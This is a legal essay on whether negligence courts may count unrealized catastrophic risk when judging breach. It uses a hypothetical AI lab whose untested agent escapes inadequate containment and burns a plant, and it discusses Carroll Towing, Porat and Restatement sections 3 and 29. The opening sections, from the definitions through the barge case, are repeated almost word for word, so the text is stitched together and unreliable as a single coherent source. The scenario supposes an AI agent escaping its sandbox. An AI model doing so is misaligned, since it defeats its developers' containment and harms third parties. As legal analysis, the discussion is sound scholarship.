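# Counting Unrealized Catastrophic Risks When Judging Breach in Ordinary AI Injury Suits

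## How a negligence case treats harms that did not happen

Negligence is the part of American tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that requires a person who carelessly injures another to pay for the injury. Car crashes, surgical mistakes and collapsing scaffolds lead to negligence suits, and a person harmed by an AI system can bring one against the company that built it. The suit concerns one injury, though the carelessness behind it may have risked much more harm.

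AI developers test their agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, inside sealed-off networks. A good seal lowers the chance that an agent gets out and damages somebody's factory, as well as the much smaller chance that it gets out and causes a catastrophe. If a developer seals the network poorly and an agent damages a factory, the owner will sue over the factory. Legal scholars disagree about whether the court may also count the risk of a catastrophe that never happened when deciding whether the developer was careless, and about whether the owner can collect damages if the court does count it.

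### What the plaintiff has to prove

The plaintiff, the person who sues, must prove the elements of the claim. Jules Coleman, a philosopher of law, lists four in *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments* (2012): duty, breach, harm and causation. Courts usually split causation into two inquiries, which makes five elements.

Duty is the obligation to take reasonable care for other people and their property. Breach is a failure to take that care on a particular occasion. Because breach depends on conduct rather than attitude, even a well-meaning driver can commit one by glancing at a phone. Factual cause links the breach to the injury. Under the traditional test, which Mark Grady sets out in *Marginal Causation and Injurer Shirking* (2015), the plaintiff must show that the missing care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. Scope of liability, which older cases call proximate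 cause, limits which harms caused by the breach the defendant must pay for. Damage is the loss itself. American courts require actual harm for liability, as Fennell notes in *The Gun and the Paperweight* (2022), so a plaintiff who has only been at risk ordinarily has no negligence claim.

A catastrophe that did not happen cannot satisfy the damage element of a negligence claim. It can still affect the case in three places, most obviously breach. Judges and juries assess breach from the moment before the accident. *Causation and Foreseeability* (Grady, 2013) gives the example of a motorist driving past a school. The court assumes he knew whatever was reasonably apparent at the time about how likely an accident was and how bad it would be. He should have driven slowly if children were crowding the sidewalk, but he could have gone faster at midnight. If he speeds past the crowd and hits one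 child, a court that finds him careless has in effect counted all the children he might have hit. Counting harms that did not happen in this way is a normal, uncontroversial part of judging breach. A catastrophe differs from the possible injuries to the other children in its size, its rarity and often its kind, and the dispute is over whether those differences matter.

Courts, by contrast, judge factual cause by looking back from the accident. In Grady's example, a motorist is driving 45 miles an hour. In one version he leaves a 90-foot skid mark before striking a jaywalking child, and the court can infer that he would have stopped in time at a proper speed. In another, the child leaps from behind a bush directly in front of the car, and only a driver going perhaps one mile an hour could have missed him. The motorist is equally careless in both versions, but he will usually pay damages only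 in the first.

To decide the scope of liability, the court identifies the risks that made the conduct careless and compares them with the harm that occurred. If a developer's conduct was careless only because it risked a catastrophe, the developer can argue that it is not liable for a smaller injury of a different kind.

Unrealized harm can also affect the size of the award. Compensatory damages exclude it because they match the plaintiff's own loss. Punitive damages, which a jury may add to punish or deter, are less closely tied to that loss. Ariel Porat, a tort theorist, observes in *Misalignments in Tort Law* (2011) that in negligence cases courts typically award them when the conduct also hurt people who are unlikely to sue, or damaged some interest of society. Those harms did occur, however, so awarding punitive damages for a disaster that was merely possible would go further.

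### The barge and the formula

The best-known method for deciding breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a Second Circuit appeal over a barge that sank in New York Harbor. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside her. Two men from a tug adjusted her lines while moving other barges, and soon afterwards the whole row broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near her bottom, and she sank. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Her bargee, or attendant, had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier and later made up a story to explain his absence.

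The tug's side wanted the barge's owner to bear part of the loss, so the court had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault if B is less than P multiplied by L, which is the expected loss. For example, a 1-in-10 chance of losing $100 is an expected loss of $10, so a person who could remove that risk for $7 and does not is careless. Hand did not assign numbers to P, L, or B for the barge. He accepted that a bargee must go ashore at times, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", but concluded that the owner should have had one aboard during working hours, given the short January days and the wartime bustle, with barges constantly being moved in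 and out.

Hand's ruling on damages shows that a breach reduces recovery only for the harm it factually caused. A bargee on board would not have stopped the row from breaking loose, because the men from the tug would have ignored his protests, so the owner recovered in full for the hole that the propeller made. But a bargee would have seen the leak and called for help, so the owner had to absorb a third of the loss from the sinking.

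The opinion also bears on unrealized harm, though Hand did not discuss the subject. He explained P and L in terms of the danger that a drifting barge poses to the vessels around her, yet the opinion records no claim by any other vessel. The dispute was over the loss to the *Anna C* and her cargo, and Hand said that an owner who would be liable for injuring others must also accept a reduction in damages when the injury is to his own barge. In the case that gave the formula its name, a harm that nobody suffered therefore helped to define the carelessness. The case offers only limited support for counting unrealized harms, because the danger to neighbors and the danger to the barge came from the same drifting, the sums were of a similar order, and no party objected.

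## How a negligence case treats harms that did not happen

Negligence is the part of American tort law (the law of civil wrongs) under which a person who carelessly injures someone else must pay for the injury. Negligence suits arise from car crashes, surgical mistakes and collapsing scaffolds, and a person harmed by an artificial intelligence system can bring one against the company that built it. The suit concerns one injury, though the carelessness behind it may have threatened much more harm.

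AI developers test their agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, inside sealed-off networks. A good seal lowers the chance that an agent gets out and damages somebody's factory, and also the much smaller chance that it gets out and causes a catastrophe. If a developer skimps on the seal and an agent damages a factory, the owner will sue over the factory. Legal scholars disagree about whether a court may also count the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen when deciding whether the developer was careless, and about whether the owner can collect if the court does.

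### What the plaintiff has to prove

The plaintiff, the person who sues, must prove a set of points called the elements of the claim. Jules Coleman, a philosopher of law, lists four in *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments* (2012): duty, breach, harm and causation. Courts usually split causation into two inquiries, which makes five elements.

Duty is the obligation to take reasonable care for other people and their possessions. Breach is a failure to take that care on a particular occasion. It depends on conduct, so even a kind driver can commit one by glancing at a phone. Factual cause connects the breach to the injury. Under the traditional test, which the law professor Mark Grady describes in *Marginal Causation and Injurer Shirking* (2015), the plaintiff must show that the missing care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. Scope of liability, called proximate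 cause in older cases, limits which harms caused by the breach the defendant must pay for. Damage is the loss itself. American courts require actual harm for liability, as Fennell notes in *The Gun and the Paperweight* (2022), so a person who was only endangered ordinarily has no negligence claim.

A catastrophe that did not happen cannot satisfy the damage element, but it can still affect other parts of the case. The most obvious is breach, because judges and juries assess breach from the moment before the accident. *Causation and Foreseeability* (Grady 2013) gives the example of a motorist driving past a school. The court judges him by what was reasonably apparent at the time about how likely an accident was and how bad it would be. If children were swarming over the sidewalk, he should have driven slowly, but he could have gone faster at midnight, when they were in bed. Suppose he speeds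 past the crowd and hits one child. When the court finds him careless, it has in effect counted all the children he might have hit, and this is uncontroversial. An unrealized catastrophe differs from the injuries the other children might have suffered in its size, its rarity and often its kind, and the dispute is over whether those differences matter.

Courts instead decide factual cause by looking back from the accident. Grady gives the example of a motorist doing 45 miles an hour. In one version, he leaves a 90-foot skid mark as he strikes a jaywalking child, and the court can infer that he would have avoided the accident at a proper speed. In another, the child leaps from behind a bush directly in front of the car, and only a driver going perhaps one mile an hour could have missed the child. The motorist was equally careless both times, but he will usually pay damages only in the first.

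To decide the scope of liability, the court compares the harm that occurred with the risks that made the conduct careless, so it must identify those risks. If only the risk of a catastrophe made a developer's conduct careless, the developer can argue that it is not liable for a smaller injury of a different kind.

Unrealized harm can also affect the amount of damages. Compensatory damages exclude it because they match the plaintiff's own loss. Punitive damages, which a jury may add to punish or deter, are less tightly tied to that loss. Ariel Porat observes in *Misalignments in Tort Law* (2011) that courts in negligence cases typically award them when the conduct also hurt people who are unlikely to sue or damaged some interest of society. Those harms did occur, however, and awarding punitive damages for a disaster that was only possible would go a step further.

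### The barge and the formula

The best-known method for deciding breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, was tied up at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside it. Two men from a tug adjusted its lines while preparing to move another barge nearby, and soon afterwards the whole row broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near the barge's bottom. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge's attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier and later made up a story to explain his absence.

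The tug's side wanted the barge's owner to bear part of the loss, so the court had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault if B is less than P multiplied by L, which is the expected loss. For example, a 1-in-10 chance of losing $100 is an expected loss of $10, and a person who could eliminate that risk for $7 but does not is careless under this test. Hand did not assign numbers to these factors in the barge case. He concluded that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during working hours because the January days were short and crews were constantly moving barges in and out of the busy wartime harbor.

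Hand's handling of the damages shows how breach and factual cause fit together. A bargee on board would not have stopped the row from breaking loose, because the men from the tug would have ignored his protests. The owner therefore recovered in full for the propeller damage. But a bargee would have found the leak and called for help, so the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

Hand did not discuss unrealized harm, but his opinion bears on it. He explained P and L by describing the danger that a drifting barge poses to the vessels around her, yet the opinion records no claim by any other vessel. The loss in dispute was to the *Anna C* and her cargo, and Hand said only that an owner who would be liable for injuring others must accept a reduction when the injury is to his own barge. A harm for which nobody sued therefore helped to define the carelessness in the case that gave the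 formula its name. This is only suggestive, because both dangers came from leaving the same barge unattended in the same harbor, and neither was a catastrophe.

Perry (2024) describes the Hand formula as the conventional definition of reasonableness, and Porat notes that the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, adopts a very similar balancing test. Porat cites scholars who found that American courts rarely mention the formula and that the standard jury instructions in most states leave it out. He replies that courts still compare, in some fashion, the burden of a precaution with the risk it would reduce. That seems right for everyday dangers, such as speeding past a crowded sidewalk, which jurors can judge by feel. They will find it much harder to judge a 1-in-10,000 chance of an enormous disaster that way.

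### The precaution that the plaintiff names

Grady reads Hand as comparing, in the barge case, the burden of one specific missing precaution with the risk it would have removed, though Hand's wording might suggest that a court adds up the whole danger of an activity. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, likewise defines B as the burden of the precaution the defendant did not take, which tort lawyers call the untaken precaution.

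The plaintiff chooses which untaken precaution the court will examine. Grady wrote in a 1989 article, quoted by Fennell, that by choosing, "the plaintiff defines the analysis that everyone else will use". The precaution must pass two tests, which Guttel (2007) quotes from Bruce Chapman in *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions*: it would have prevented the injury, and it was reasonable to require. Grady noticed a tension between the tests. A small omission is easy to call unreasonable, because correcting it would have cost little, but correcting it is less likely to have prevented the injury.

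Fennell explains why defendants do not get to choose which precaution they would have taken. A defendant who took no care could always point to a cheap one that would have satisfied the law without helping the plaintiff. This problem arose in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel*, a 1970 California case about a drowning in a hotel pool. The law required the hotel either to provide a lifeguard or to post a sign saying there was none. It would have helped the hotel to say that it would have chosen the sign, but the court made it show that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the drowning.

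Plaintiffs can also overreach, by counting the benefits of parts of a precaution that would not have prevented their injury. In *Accidents and Aggregates* (2018), Fennell works through a standard example in which a ball flies out of an unfenced cricket ground at a height of seven feet ten inches and kills a pedestrian. An eight-foot fence would have stopped the ball. It would have cost $1,000 and saved $1,200 in expected accidents, so the club looks careless. But the first six feet would have cost $800 and saved $1,100, while the last two would have cost $200 and saved $100. The club was careless only in not building a six-foot fence, which would not have stopped this ball, so under the usual doctrine the pedestrian's family loses. Fennell doubts that courts should divide precautions so finely, but a defendant who omitted an expensive safeguard with several functions has good reason to argue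 that they should.

### Losses that courts pay for, and losses they mostly do not

Courts compensate most readily for bodily injury and property damage. A plaintiff who has suffered either can also recover the resulting financial losses, such as wages missed in the hospital. A plaintiff with only financial losses, which lawyers call pure economic loss, generally recovers nothing in negligence. Courts are similarly wary of distress without other harm, and most compensate a bystander for shock only if the bystander saw the accident happen and the victim was a close relative. Their reasons include the difficulty of proof, the risk of exaggerated claims and the fear of unlimited liability.

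These limits matter in AI cases. If an agent breaks into a company's computers, the company may lose customers and working days and face a large repair bill, even though every machine is intact. The suit may then depend on whether the court finds any property damage.

Harms for which courts award no damages, such as some kinds of distress, raise the same puzzle as the catastrophe on a small scale. Porat imagines a precaution that costs 7 and would reduce expected harm by 10, where half of that harm is distress for which no court would award damages. A defendant who skips the precaution is careless if the distress counts, because 7 is less than 10, but not if it is left out, because 7 is more than 5. Porat says he is not certain what courts would do. If they count the distress when judging care but award no damages for it, the result is what he calls a misalignment between the risks that set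 the standard of care and the harms for which the defendant pays.

### A laboratory with a containment budget

Suppose that a laboratory can remove two dangers by spending $40 million a year on containing the AI agents it tests. One is an ordinary accident, in which an agent gets out, interferes with the controls of a nearby plant and starts a fire. The other is a catastrophe. The figures are invented, and nobody could measure the catastrophe's probability.

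| Danger that containment removes | Chance per year | Size of loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accident | 1 in 10 | $100 million | $10 million |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $100 million |
| Both | | | $110 million |

The laboratory decides not to pay for containment. Within the year an agent escapes and the plant burns, causing $100 million in injuries and ruined equipment, but no catastrophe follows. The workers and the plant's owner sue, naming containment as the untaken precaution.

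If the court counts only the ordinary accident, there is no breach, because the expected loss of $10 million is less than the $40 million cost of containment. Counting the catastrophe as well raises the expected loss to $110 million, so there is a breach.

The example avoids several other disputes. The fire injures people and destroys property, so the limits on liability for economic loss and distress do not apply. Containment would have prevented the fire, which settles factual cause. The $40 million covers every cost of containment, including costs to third parties, because Perry objects that the usual formula ignores the harm that precautions can do to them. The example also assumes that both dangers are foreseeable, because courts leave unforeseeable harms out of the standard of care.

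The laboratory must also buy all of the containment or none of it. If an $8 million filter would have prevented the fire, the plaintiffs would prove breach by comparing $8 million with $10 million, without mentioning catastrophe. If instead $15 million of the budget went on measures that stop only fires and $25 million on measures that stop only catastrophes, the laboratory would use the argument about the cricket fence. It would say that omitting the fire measures, which would have saved the plant, was not careless, and that omitting the catastrophe measures was careless but made no difference to the plant.

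Counting the catastrophe changes the outcome only when the precaution costs more than $10 million and less than $110 million. A laboratory that refused to spend $5 million is in breach whether or not the catastrophe is counted, and one that refused to spend $150 million is not in breach either way. The outcome also depends on the catastrophe's yearly probability, which is the hardest number to know. If the precaution costs $40 million, counting the catastrophe puts the laboratory in breach only if that probability is above about 1 in 33,000. At 1 in 100,000, the combined expected loss falls to $20 million and the laboratory is not in breach.

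The court must decide which expected loss to use. If it uses $10 million, it must find that the laboratory acted reasonably when it declined to spend $40 million to remove $110 million of expected loss, most of which would have fallen on people who are not parties to the suit. Using $110 million means finding the laboratory in breach because of an event that did not occur, based on a probability that no plaintiff can prove precisely.

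The other question is whether the workers and the plant's owner can recover damages once the court has found a breach. The laboratory will argue that only the risk of catastrophe, not the risk of fire, justified containment, and that a careless defendant pays only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct careless. The plaintiffs will answer that containment would have saved the plant, and that the risk of fire was part of the total risk that justified containment. Even if they win, they collect only $100 million for the fire. A laboratory planning its budget would count that as an expected cost of $10 million a year, compared with $40 million for the safeguard.

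## The view that breach counts every foreseeable risk

The injured workers and the plant's owner would want the court to adopt Porat's view. He argues that courts should judge a defendant's care by every foreseeable risk that the missing precaution would have reduced, and award damages for harm from any of those risks. If he is right, the danger of a catastrophe helps the plaintiffs prove breach and does not stop them from collecting damages for the fire.

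### Why the same risks should set care and damages

In Porat's first example, a man creates a foreseeable risk to his neighbor's property. The expected harm is 10, and the man could remove the risk for 7. He does nothing, the harm occurs, and a court makes him pay for all of it. The court uses the same risk to find him careless and to decide what he must pay for. Porat calls this the alignment principle and regards it as the norm in negligence law.

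The match gives people a reason to take care. If courts awarded only half of the loss, the man would expect to pay 5, and he would rather pay that than spend 7 on safety. Sometimes a partial award would be enough. When a precaution costs 2 and the expected harm is 100, a defendant who expects to pay more than 2 percent of the harm will take the precaution. But courts seldom know such figures, so Porat prefers a rule that works without them, under which a careless defendant pays for the whole harm.

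He also claims support from corrective justice theorists, who see tort law as making wrongdoers repair the losses they wrongly cause. They too would compensate a victim for harm from the risks that made the conduct careless. Coleman, one of the theorists he cites, replied in *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments* that this kind of matching may interest economists but need not interest tort law.

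### The stairway and the loaded gun

Section 29 of the *Restatement (Third)* limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless, which sounds like the alignment principle. Porat objects to how courts identify those risks. He thinks they often single out the unusual risk, treat it as the only reason the defendant was careless, and refuse damages for harm from the ordinary risk.

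Porat's main example is a factory with 100 employees, five of them disabled, and a stairway without railings. Two employees fall, one disabled and one able-bodied, and railings would have saved both. Courts have held that employers do not need railings in similar workplaces with no disabled employees. In Porat's example, the court finds the employer careless because of the five disabled employees. Porat expects the court to compensate the disabled employee but not the able-bodied one.

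He then supposes that railings cost 80 and reduce expected harm by 30 for able-bodied employees and by 60 for disabled employees. Neither reduction alone justifies the cost, but the combined reduction of 90 does. The employer is therefore careless only because both groups use the stairs. A court that compensates only the disabled employee relies on the danger to able-bodied employees to find breach, then ignores that danger when awarding damages.

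Such a court also fails to protect the disabled employees. An employer who is liable only to them expects to pay 60, which is less than the 80 that railings cost, so he leaves the stairs as they are. The disabled employees are compensated if they fall, but most people would rather avoid the injury. Porat concedes that the problem would disappear if the expected harm to disabled employees were 100, because the employer would then install railings even if he were liable only to them. As with partial damages, he does not think courts have the numbers they would need to tell these cases apart.

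In an example from the *Restatement*, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The *Restatement* denies recovery because the danger that made the hunter careless was that she might shoot someone. Porat disagrees. If it was foreseeable that she would drop the gun, he includes the risk to her toe in the "cluster of risks" that made the hunter careless, even if that risk alone would not have made him so.

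The gun is a harder case for Porat than the stairway. The employer was careless only if the danger to able-bodied employees counted, whereas the hunter would have been careless even if the gun could not have hurt anyone's toe. Porat has a better example for this situation. Suppose that a court would require railings for 500 able-bodied employees but not for 100, and that a firm grows from 100 to 500 without installing them. Nobody would say that only the 400 new employees can recover, even though the court could have found breach without counting the original 100. On the earlier figures, railings would save the new employees alone roughly 125, which is more than the railings cost.

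This shows that a risk can support recovery even when the finding of breach did not depend on it, but not that courts should ignore differences in kind. Old and new employees face the same danger of falling, whereas a broken toe is very different from a gunshot wound.

Porat suspects that courts overlook ordinary risks because people explain events by whatever is most vivid. If so, the problem should be especially bad in AI cases, because a court that hears weeks of testimony about catastrophe may well conclude that containment was meant only to prevent catastrophe.

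### What the Restatement supports

Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third)*, reprinted in H2O's open casebook chapter *Breach of Duty*, lists three primary factors for judging care: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, the "foreseeable severity of any harm that may ensue", and the burden of precautions. The words "any harm" support Porat's view because they do not limit the inquiry to the harm the plaintiff suffered. Steenson (2023) explains that the drafters also moved foreseeability from duty to breach. Under that approach, a laboratory would argue that a catastrophe was unforeseeable when the court considers breach.

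In a comment to section 3, the drafters accepted an even broader point, which Porat had made with the law professor Robert Cooter, that risks to oneself also count. Suppose that slowing down would take up time worth 10 to a driver, and would reduce the expected harm to other people by 8 and to himself by 7. Courts have usually compared 10 with 8 and found no carelessness, while Cooter and Porat compare 10 with 15. If the danger to a driver helps determine the care he owes a stranger, it is hard to see why danger to third parties should not. Cooter and Porat later collected their work on incentives in *Getting Incentives Right* (2014).

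The American Law Institute's separate volume on products liability uses similarly general language. A product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks of harm and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The test does not single out the risk that injured the plaintiff, so the calculation in a design case can cover every user. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* recounts one such case, in which Maria Calles argued that childproofing Scripto's cigarette lighters would have cost the company $50 million and prevented $200 million to $270 million in deaths and injuries. The Illinois Supreme Court accepted that a jury could find Scripto careless, and the parties settled.

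The *Restatement* gives this view limited support. It does not bind a court until that court adopts it, and the text of section 3 gives no guidance on a catastrophe whose probability nobody can measure.

### How courts have weighed harms to other people

The clearest decision is *Davis v. Consolidated Rail Corporation* (Posner, 1986), by Richard Posner, a federal judge who helped found the economic analysis of law. Lonny Davis, a railcar inspector, had crawled under a stopped train in an Illinois rail yard without putting up the blue flag that warns crews not to move a train. The crew moved the train without blowing the horn, and the wheels cut off one of his legs below the knee and most of his other foot. The jury set his loss at $3 million and reduced it by a third for his own carelessness.

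The railroad, Conrail, argued that it had not been careless. The chance that someone was under a car was low, but Posner wrote that the jury also had to consider "any other, similar accidents that the precaution would have prevented". The horn would also have protected an inspector leaning on a car, a worker repairing a roof and a brakeman straddling two cars. With those accidents included, the probability was significant, and blowing a horn took almost no effort. Davis kept his award. As far as the opinion shows, nobody was leaning on a car or repairing a roof that day, so Posner was counting harms that had not happened.

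*Davis* is much better authority for adding up similar accidents than for adding a catastrophe to them. Every accident on Posner's list involved a person injured near a train that moved without warning. He was applying Illinois law in a federal court, so the Illinois courts were free to disagree. He also decided only that a rational jury could have found Conrail careless. His opinions may carry less weight than their fame suggests. The legal scholar Levmore examined some of Posner's best-known torts decisions partly to explain why they had not been more influential.

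Other decisions are mixed. Porat reports a 1997 Georgia appeal in which a person who was neither disabled nor elderly fell on a badly designed access ramp. The court held that the state's disability access law did not help the plaintiff, but it found the developer liable in ordinary negligence. This is close to the result Porat wants for his able-bodied employee. In 2001, Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the care a bus company had to take to protect passengers from criminals depended partly on the danger to the company's own property. But Porat could not find an American case in which anyone had raised the argument about risks to oneself. Posner himself left out such a risk in 1993, when he counted the danger to ships that might hit a dock's slip but not the danger to the slip.

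*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid*, which Sykes discusses, resembles the laboratory's case. A tank car leaked four thousand gallons of a flammable and highly toxic chemical, and the authorities evacuated the neighborhood. There was no fire and nobody was hurt, but the railroad had to pay just under $1 million for the cleanup. It sued the shipper for negligence and for strict liability, which does not require carelessness. The case is known for its ruling on strict liability, and it does not settle whether a court judging carelessness should count the risk of a fire that did not happen.

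### The laboratory under this view

On Porat's view, the court compares the laboratory's $40 million containment budget with the full $110 million of expected loss and finds a breach. Of that expected loss, $10 million comes from fires and $100 million from catastrophes. The workers and the plant's owner recover their $100 million because a fire was foreseeable and containment would have prevented this one.

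The laboratory is like the hunter because the danger of a catastrophe was enough by itself to require containment. The danger of fire would affect whether containment was required only if containment cost between $100 million and $110 million. At $105 million, the plaintiffs could use Porat's stairway argument unchanged. At $40 million, they need his broader claim that every foreseeable risk belongs to the cluster, whether or not it was needed to prove breach.

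His efficiency argument is also weaker here. An employer who must compensate everyone who falls expects to pay 90, so he buys railings for 80. The laboratory expects to pay only $10 million a year for fires, and the other $100 million in expected harm affects its decisions only if somebody could collect a trillion dollars from it after a catastrophe. Awarding damages for the fire still removes an excuse that would otherwise leave the workers with nothing.

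### Whether courts may add up risks to different people

Some scholars object to adding together the dangers to many people, as Porat's total does. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* illustrates the objection with the Ford Pinto. In the 1970s Ford argued that it was not careless to leave out an $11 part that would have prevented deadly explosions, because installing it in every car would have cost $137 million and saved only $49.5 million. The jury found Ford negligent anyway. Under the article's proposal, a court would first compare the largest burden the precaution would place on any one person with the largest expected loss any one person would face without it. It would compare the totals only if those two were roughly equal. Ford fails the first comparison, since $11 a car is a small burden beside the danger of burning to death.

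The case for this method rests on impartiality, which means not treating other people's interests as mattering less than one's own. A builder who refuses to pay for scaffolding that costs less than his neighbor's expected loss is favoring himself, and he is rightly in breach under the usual formula. With two people, impartiality and minimizing total cost lead to the same result. The results can differ when thousands of people would each save a few cents and a handful would lose their homes.

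This objection may not help the laboratory much. If four million customers and shareholders shared the $40 million, each would lose $10. A worker at the plant faces a 1-in-10 chance each year of a fire at work, surely a larger stake than $10. The court could find a breach on that comparison without considering the catastrophe. The catastrophe might count as well, because if a court valued a life at $10 million, a person with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of dying in it would have an expected loss of $1,000 a year. The laboratory would have a stronger case if a single founder had to pay the whole $40 million. The plant's owner would have a weaker case than the workers if it were a large company whose shareholders each lost a little.

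Richard Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, objects to the formula more broadly. He argues that most people think it unjust to impose substantial, foreseeable risks on others only for one's own benefit, even when the gain exceeds the expected loss. Under that standard the workers could probably win on the danger of fire alone, since a 1-in-10 chance is substantial. It is less clear whether a 1-in-10,000 chance would also count as substantial.

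The objection weakens the precedents for adding risks together. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* traces the standard reading of the formula as a comparison of totals to an early article by Posner, who later wrote the opinion in *Davis*. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Hand called a drifting barge "a menace to those about her", but the paper points out that he weighed the burdens and losses of individuals and did not total them when he could have.

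### Whether a speculative catastrophe makes every omission careless

If the possible loss is large enough, almost any conduct can count as a breach under the formula. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 trillion is an expected loss of $100 million, and a plaintiff who could show a jury such figures could call the laboratory careless for omitting nearly any safeguard that cost less.

Existing law gives the laboratory some protection. The plaintiff must name a precaution that would have prevented the injury and also show how much it would have reduced the danger of catastrophe, which is harder than showing that the danger exists. *Davis* shows that an omission is not always careless, even when the risks of all the accidents it could cause are added together. The plaintiff in that case also argued that a crew member should have walked the length of the train and looked under all fifty cars.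 Posner rejected this because it might have taken an hour and the chance of finding someone was slight. He wrote that when the probability is very low, courts are unlikely to require elaborate precautions even if the loss would be large. This is not always true as arithmetic, because a large enough loss outweighs any small probability, but it would help the laboratory if judges do behave this way.

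The laboratory can also insist that the court count every foreseeable cost of the safeguard. Perry imagines a bus driver who could slow down at a cost of $50 and reduce the expected harm to pedestrians by $500. The passengers are medical practitioners, and delaying them would cost $480 in lost medical services. Under the traditional formula, which leaves out that loss, the driver would be in breach for not slowing down, even though doing so would cost $530 to save $500. Likewise, if containment would delay a useful medical system by a year, the court should count the harm to patients who would have to wait.

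None of this solves the problem of proof. The catastrophe puts the laboratory in breach if its probability exceeds about 1 in 33,000 a year, but that threshold is based on a loss of $1 trillion. If the plaintiff's expert says the loss would be $10 trillion, a probability of about 1 in 330,000 a year is enough. A jury would have no accident record against which to check either number.

Porat's view allows courts to leave such dangers out, because he would count all foreseeable risks only where no special policy consideration weighs against it. He cites *Home Office v. Dorset Yacht Co.*, a 1970 English case about inmates who escaped from a poorly supervised camp and damaged property. The judges limited the government's duty to people near the camp, although inmates could foreseeably have injured people farther away. Porat suggests that the fear of crushing liability could justify the limit,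 since the government might otherwise restrict inmates too severely. An American court worried about unprovable catastrophes could limit AI laboratories' duty in a similar way. It would then consider only the $10 million danger of fire and excuse the laboratory from buying the $40 million safeguard. By Porat's own analysis, a standard that low leads to too little care however large the damages are, because a defendant who meets it pays nothing.

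## The view that recovery is limited to the risks that made the conduct careless

A laboratory that loses on breach can still argue that it owes the workers nothing, because only the danger of a catastrophe made it careless. This argument relies on section 29 of the *Restatement (Third)*, the harm-within-the-risk rule, which Porat wants to loosen.

### How a court applies section 29

According to Steenson, the key question under section 29 is whether the plaintiff's harm was of the same general type as the harms the defendant's carelessness threatened.

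Iowa adopted the section in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (Hecht, 2009), a suit over a trampoline. A couple took the trampoline apart and left the pieces loose in their yard, thirty-eight feet from a gravel road. A few weeks later a storm blew the top onto the road, and a driver swerved to avoid it and rolled his car. The trial judge dismissed the suit because he thought the accident unforeseeable. The Iowa Supreme Court sent it back for trial because a jury could find that the couple should have known that strong winds occur in Iowa in September, and that a crash was among the harms they risked by leaving the pieces there.

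Hecht accepted the drafters' reasons for the rule: it is fairly simple to apply, fits the intuition that liability should be proportionate to the wrong, and allows for the facts of each case. The US Supreme Court also cited section 29 in *Paroline v. United States* (2014), excerpted in H2O's *Scope of the Risk*, where it explained that a limit of this kind excludes consequences so remote that they are "mere fortuity".

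Most American courts have instead asked whether the harm was foreseeable. The drafters thought that the two tests largely give the same result in negligence cases, because only foreseeable risks can make a person careless. They preferred their own because a foreseeability test leaves unclear who must foresee what, and when. But the tests can give different results when a harm was foreseeable but too small or too unlikely to require the precaution, as the fire at the plant was. The workers would have little trouble meeting a foreseeability test, but under section 29 the laboratory could argue that the fire was not among the risks that made its conduct careless.

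The drafters' instructions for judges do not settle that argument. They require a judge who is considering ending a case before the jury's verdict to look at every harm that a jury could treat as the basis for calling the conduct careless. The laboratory would say that a fire risk of $10 million a year could not be the basis for requiring a $40 million safeguard, while the workers would say that it could be part of the basis.

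### The gun and the broken toe

Doyle (2011), in *Hill v. Damm*, reproduces the drafters' gun illustration in full. The hunter is Richard, and the child who breaks her toe is Kim, his friend's nine-year-old daughter. Richard is not liable for the injury, and the drafters specify that the gun is neither especially heavy nor awkward to hold.

The gun's weight matters because, if the gun had been too heavy for a nine-year-old, the danger to her feet might itself have made Richard careless, and the broken toe would then be within the risk. Since Kim could manage the gun, handing it to her unloaded would have been acceptable, and it would still have broken her toe. *The Gun and the Paperweight* notes the tort scholar Jane Stapleton's point that the case can therefore be treated as a matter of factual cause. Richard was careless because the gun was loaded, and the shells did not contribute to the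 broken toe.

This explanation works because Richard could have removed the danger of shooting without changing the weight. The railings on Porat's stairway and containment in the running example cannot be divided so as to remove one risk and leave the other.

### Unexpected accidents and unexpected injuries

A plaintiff does not have to show that anyone could have predicted exactly how the accident happened. The usual authority is *Hughes v. Lord Advocate*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1963. Post Office workers in Edinburgh went on a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore. A lamp fell into the hole, the paraffin vapor exploded, and one of the boys, aged eight, fell in and was severely burned. The lower courts ruled against him because nobody could have expected an explosion. The Lords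 let him recover because anyone could have foreseen that a child playing with an oil lamp might burn himself.

A year later, in *Doughty v. Turner Manufacturing*, the English Court of Appeal ruled the other way. Workers at a factory let an asbestos-cement cover slip into a bath of molten cyanide. The obvious danger was a splash, but no splash hurt anyone. A minute or two later the heat set off a chemical change in the cover, and the liquid erupted over a man standing nearby. Nobody then knew that such a cover would react this way. The court held that the employer did not have to pay, because an eruption was a different danger from a splash.

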